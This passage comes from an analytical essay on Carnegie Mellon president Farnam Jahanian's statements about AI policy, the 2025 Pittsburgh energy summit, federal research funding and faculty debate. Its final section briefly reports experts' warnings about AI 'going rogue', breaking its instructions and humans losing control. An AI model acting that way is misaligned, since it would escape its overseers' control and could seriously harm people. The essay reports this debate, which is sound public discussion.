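The order's biggest limitation is that it covers only generative AI in state agencies. It does not apply to the housing algorithm that CommunityAI studied, which predicts events rather than generating text and is run by a county. The rules that CMU helped the state carry out therefore did not cover the clearest harm that the initiative's researchers documented.

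### What Jahanian has said

Jahanian has been much less specific on these subjects than his faculty. At the signing, he praised Shapiro for recognizing AI's "potential and the urgency of this moment". Carnegie Mellon University's *Gov. Shapiro Visits CMU, Birthplace of AI, To Sign Executive Order* quotes him on CMU's "remarkable legacy of developing and using AI for good" and on how its scientists, humanists and artists work together. He made the same case for collaboration in his inaugural address, but it offers no practical guidance for state agencies.

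He came closer to a policy in 2024, when NIST funded AIMSEC. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, he called standards and tools for trustworthy AI a "critical missing piece" and said the center's work would lead to them. The gap is real, but he didn't say who should have to meet the standards, a question Krishnan had answered for federal agencies a year earlier.

Jahanian's clearest remark on fairness was about transport. When CMU won $20 million in 2023 for a center on the safety of autonomous vehicles and similar technology, he praised its focus on "equal access to safe and sustainable transportation for all communities." He was talking about who benefits from a technology, the concern he had taken up from David Brooks in 2018, and not about whether an algorithm judges people fairly.

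His caution is understandable. A president speaks for a whole university, and professors who disagree about regulation might resent his taking a side. He may also reasonably leave technical proposals to people who study the subject. But he has authority over CMU's own use of AI, and he could ask its departments to answer Ghani's three questions before they buy a system, without taking a position on what Congress should do.

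In February 2019, Jahanian told graduates of CMU's Qatar campus about the university's work on both AI and ethics, and said that its students examine the impact of the technology it develops. CMU summarized the speech under the headline "Ethics Integral to Education". That same month, the US Army opened its AI task force at a CMU robotics center in Pittsburgh, where Jahanian welcomed the guests, and in March the Army and CMU announced a $72 million research agreement. Some of the technology was for rescue work and some for the battlefield. People who believe that ethics is integral to education can still disagree about which of those projects a university should accept. A reviewer could start with Ghani's questions about what a system is for and how it affects the people who encounter it.

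## The 2025 Pittsburgh AI summit and the case for public investment

On 15 July 2025, Jahanian welcomed a larger and more controversial group of guests to CMU for the first Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit. Dave McCormick, a Republican US senator from Pennsylvania, convened the meeting and asked CMU to host it. President Trump, Governor Shapiro and the chief executives of about 50 companies attended, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Energy and Innovation Summit Brings Government and Industry Leadership to CMU*.

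CMU helped organize an exhibition of research and products, and its faculty wrote 29 position statements on AI and energy. Jahanian gave a short welcome and joined the first panel, "The AI Race And How To Win It", where he said the country could not win "without winning the race for talent."

Energy, technology and investment firms announced about $90 billion of investment in Pennsylvania (Clifford, in *$92 billion*, gives the slightly higher figure). The Keystone reported that the money was for energy supply and for infrastructure to support data centers. The total is about 200 times what CMU spends on federally funded research in a year. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the companies will spread their spending over several years and may have counted projects they had already planned. The money is also private investment in energy and infrastructure, whereas Jahanian spent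 much of 2025 defending public funding for research.

### The case for the summit

Jahanian argued for the summit in the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* the day before it opened. He began his opinion piece, "The AI summit: Very good for Western Pennsylvania", by asking how the United States could keep its edge in AI, energy and advanced technology. In a letter to Carnegie Mellon University that day, which the university published, he pointed readers to the piece and made much the same case. He wrote that the summit would bring hundreds of influential people to campus to work on urgent problems in energy and AI. He added that the university had been at the heart of Pittsburgh's recovery for more than 25 years and should renew its commitment to the region's prosperity.

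The headline is about a region but the opening question is about a country, and what helps one may do little for the other. A data center can strengthen the national AI industry but provide few local jobs after construction ends. Bateman (2025), a local columnist, had seen earlier Pittsburgh booms bring few benefits. He mentioned University of Pittsburgh secretaries earning $38,000 a year while houses in one neighborhood were listed at $700,000. Even so, this summit felt different to him, partly because Shapiro and McCormick had shared a stage without attacking each other.

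Energy was the other local worry. Jahanian discussed it two months later in Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 9*, a podcast he recorded at CMU with Rene Haas, the chip designer's chief executive. He said that data centers' share of American electricity would rise from 2% to about 12% within a few years. The 2% was already out of date, since Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had put the 2023 share at 4.4%, and 12% was the top of the laboratory's range for 2028. But he was right that demand was growing fast. He wanted more investment in the energy system and more research on climate effects, efficient computing and cutting emissions from industries such as steel.

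Such research should help in the long run, but a household near a new data center will want to know sooner who is paying for the extra power lines.

### Objections on campus

Most of the recorded objections from CMU were to Trump, not AI. About 1,500 students and staff signed a petition urging the university to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trump visit sparks protests at Pittsburgh AI summit* (2025). Speakers at a rally near campus criticized CMU for hosting a president whose administration had cut research funding, revoked international students' visas and investigated diversity programs.

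A smaller group met Jahanian in person and brought a letter from McDonough, an assistant professor of chemistry, that 31 faculty and staff and 10 students and alumni had signed. TribLive reported that the group wanted CMU to move the summit off campus, withdraw as host and hold a town hall first. CMU still hosted the summit on campus, where Pittsburgh City Paper found hundreds of protesters along Forbes Avenue. In August, Jahanian announced two town halls for September, but these were about the university's plans and finances (Trotter, 2025, *Carnegie Mellon president discusses finances ahead of town halls*).

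In his letter on the eve of the summit, Jahanian replied that a university must be a "convener", a place where people who disagree can meet. He added that CMU had openly opposed the administration on research cuts and international students. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that hosting Trump meant endorsing him, but a weaker answer to the request for a town hall, which was also a request to convene people who disagreed.

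The Fence, a campus landmark that students have painted with messages for about a century, tested the principle further. In the days before the summit, a group used it to call for protest. CMU argued for keeping the Fence outside the Secret Service's security perimeter so that people could reach it. On the morning of the summit, students repainted it with a personal attack on Trump. Jahanian had the message painted over and barred new ones until the following week.

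Jahanian explained in a letter, published by Carnegie Mellon University, that he objected to the message because it was an anonymous personal attack, not because of its viewpoint, and that outsiders might take it for the university's own opinion. The painters did not stay anonymous, as Trotter (2025) reported on 17 July in *Carnegie Mellon temporarily shuts down The Fence in wake of anti-Trump message* that members of the College Democrats had led them. To his credit, Jahanian had tolerated several days of protest, but he removed this message on the one day when its target might have seen it.

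### The argument for federal money

Jahanian made a fuller case for public investment in a June 2026 interview with *Scientific American* (Nuwer, 2026, *Farnam Jahanian*). He said that AI could greatly shorten the time between an idea and its use, while competition from other countries was growing. He argued that American leadership in science had rested for more than 75 years on a partnership between universities and the federal government, and that Washington was threatening serious cuts when that leadership most depended on federal funding. He also said that the country should share the benefits of innovation broadly, for strategic as well as moral reasons.

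AI speeds up research, but this alone does not show that the government should pay for more of it. If AI lets a scientist do twice as much, Congress could decide to get the same results for half the price. Jahanian needs to show that the additional discoveries would be worth their cost. That seems likely in medicine and energy, where laboratories and clinical trials still need funding even when analysis is faster.

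His history is sound and the Internet is a good example, but it is a less exact guide to AI today because companies largely fund the leading systems themselves. Federal grants still matter to those companies because the grants pay to train many of the researchers they hire. This is probably the best reading of his remark about a race for talent. On the podcast, Haas gave another reason for public investment: companies work to product schedules, so universities are better placed to do long-range research on sustainability and energy efficiency.

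CMU's research totals did not yet clearly show harm from cuts. In March 2026 Jahanian told the university that it spent more than $727 million a year on research, about $456 million (63%) of it federal. Carnegie Mellon University's *Jahanian Says This Moment is Tailor-Made for CMU* (2026) also reported record growth in research. These figures are consistent with his warning, because a grant can last several years and a fall in new awards takes time to reduce total spending, but they mean the warning was mostly about the future.

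Private donors could not easily fill the gap. In September 2026 the investor Kenneth Griffin gave CMU $3 billion, with $2 billion for a new campus in Miami and $1 billion for Pittsburgh. If CMU invested the whole Pittsburgh share and spent 5% of it each year, it would have $50 million a year, about 11% of its annual federal research spending, and few universities can expect that much from a donor.

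Jahanian did not explain why sharing the benefits is strategic, but he spoke of wider access to education and of rebuilding public trust. When a talented student can't afford college, the country loses a potential scientist, and voters who see no gain from research may stop paying for it. These are good reasons, but they cover only part of what fairness might require. They support a scholarship for a gifted teenager more strongly than compensation for a retired couple whose electricity bill has gone up. To justify compensating the couple, Jahanian would have to rely on the moral reason.

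At an October 2025 summit on health and AI at the University of Pittsburgh, Jahanian called AI "the most global technology in human history" and credited contributions from every place on Earth, according to The Pitt News. That description fits awkwardly with the idea of a race between countries. A country can depend on foreign researchers and still want to be ahead, but then restrictions on international students hurt its own chances, as Jahanian has argued.

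### Suing the government and working for it

Jahanian's dispute with Washington began with overhead. A research grant pays the direct costs of a project, such as salaries and equipment, and adds a percentage for shared costs such as buildings and administration. Each university negotiates its percentage with the government. On a project with $1 million in direct costs, a university with a 50% rate would receive another $500,000. Under a 15% cap, it would receive $150,000 and have to find the other $350,000 elsewhere.

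The National Institutes of Health announced such a cap in February 2025, and the National Science Foundation followed in May. CMU told its staff and students that it had joined lawsuits that the Association of American Universities organized against both caps. Jahanian said that the first would "drastically undercut" the ability of research universities to do their work. Federal judges blocked the first cap in April and the second in June.

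Between the two lawsuits, Jahanian wrote in a letter that the potential harm to the nation's research "is real", according to WVIA's *CMU president pens letter addressing federal funding turmoil, China ties* (2025). In April he joined nearly 200 college presidents in condemning "unprecedented government overreach and political interference". He was the only signatory from southwestern Pennsylvania, according to a news report reproduced by Carnegie Mellon University. He had an obvious financial interest in the lawsuits, but signing the April letter carried some risk for a university that gets most of its research money from the federal government.

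CMU continued to work for the federal government. In June 2025, three weeks before the summit, the Department of Defense renewed CMU's contract to run the Software Engineering Institute for another five years. The institute researches software and cybersecurity for the military. CMU had also been involved in the Army's AI work since 2019, through the task force and the $72 million agreement.

Suing one agency while working for another is not inconsistent. But the military work complicates the hope Jahanian expressed in the *Scientific American* interview that American science will turn discovery into impact "for the benefit of all." Everyone can use a new battery or a cure, whereas a weapon is useful to an army partly because its opponents lack it. Some military research is defensive or finds civilian uses, and soldiers will be safer with properly tested AI. Still, "national security" and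 "the benefit of all" are separate reasons for public spending, and a project can serve one without the other.

### Promoting AI and scrutinizing it

The best case for doing both at one university is that the people who build AI often know where it fails, and that scrutiny needs funding too. AIMSEC runs on a federal award, so a cut in research money could stop its testing of AI systems while companies keep building them. CMU's statements for the 2025 summit covered protecting communities as well as AI's demand for power. Critics also get to speak on campus. On 2 October 2026, CMU was the venue for a meeting on data centers whose advertised speakers included a CMU engineer, a member of Congress and a coalition that opposes data centers in Philadelphia. The Community-Centered AI Infrastructure Summit (2026) was to include work on a community action plan and a discussion of who pays for electricity.

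The case against is about money and influence. In his March 2026 address, Jahanian welcomed growing support from industry partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the commencement speech that May. Jahanian ended a July letter to CMU's supporters (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) with Huang's view that every technological revolution has created fear as well as opportunity, and that societies which engage with technology openly, responsibly and optimistically "expand human potential far more than we diminish it." Huang's company sells the chips that much of AI runs on, so he stands to gain a great deal if people accept this view.

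The July letter also called it a priority to study AI's effects on human cognition and ethics, because people must understand how technology shapes the mind "to harness it to improve human life." This does support scrutiny, but it assumes that the study will lead to better ways to use AI. A researcher might instead find that schools should keep a particular product out of the classroom. The title of the summit's first panel, about how to win a race, similarly assumed that the decision to compete had already been made.

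On balance, CMU can both promote and scrutinize AI because different people do each. Doing both is harder for Jahanian, who as president has to raise money from the companies and agencies whose AI his faculty examine. His public statements lean toward promotion, as expected in his job, and are a poor guide to what his faculty think.

### Catastrophic risk

CMU faculty disagreed in public at a university conference on AI in March 2025 (Robinson-Johnson, 2025, *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI*). Carol Smith compared releasing AI to letting unregulated microwave ovens into people's kitchens. Her colleague Zico Kolter, who leads CMU's machine-learning department and sits on OpenAI's board, said it did "a great disservice to us" to claim that AI was not ready because nobody could verify it.

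Smith's comparison is good up to a point. Safety standards did not stop people from buying microwaves, and probably made them more willing to. But engineers knew to measure leaking radiation. Nobody has an equally clear measurement for a chatbot, so requiring developers to verify a system first could mean a very long wait. Kolter would not accept that wait, and Smith could reply that the missing test is a reason for caution.

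Kolter also gave the gravest warning of the day. He thought it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but that if people lost control of the world, there was a very high chance of a disaster that could kill large numbers of people, such as a whole country permanently losing its power supply. He did not say how likely such a loss of control was. An audience member from Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, also spoke. Smith praised his commitment but opposed a pause, saying it would give a lead to "the organizations that have all the resources."

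Both the more cautious speaker and the one who feared a mass tragedy opposed a pause. Their views are easier to understand as answers to separate questions about how bad the worst outcome could be, what tests should come before release, and who would gain from a delay.

By September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies were themselves calling for a global slowdown. A CMU professor who specializes in AI security told a Pittsburgh television station that the risk of AI "going rogue" was very real but that the dire warnings were misplaced, according to CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026). Both claims can be true, because an AI system could break its instructions and do serious damage without threatening humanity. Three academics are too few to represent CMU, but they show that some of its experts take loss of control seriously while disagreeing about what to do.

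Jahanian did not mention loss of control, mass-casualty disasters or slowing AI development in his letter before the summit, the *Scientific American* interview or the July 2026 letter. These subjects are also absent from CMU's account of his March 2026 address. He may have discussed them elsewhere, and all four statements came before the companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. The closest he came was the quotation from Huang, which treats fear as something that normally accompanies progress. Fear has accompanied many technologies, but some fears were justified and led to useful action, such as the treaties that limit nuclear weapons.

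Shapiro was more direct at an AI conference in Pittsburgh on 17 September 2026, where protesters had chanted "data centers kill" outside earlier that morning. He said that he was not a "doomer" but had "real concerns", and called for more regulation (Crow 2026, *Top AI leaders traded full-blown optimism for apprehension*). Jahanian could acknowledge the danger in similar terms without taking a side between Kolter and Smith.
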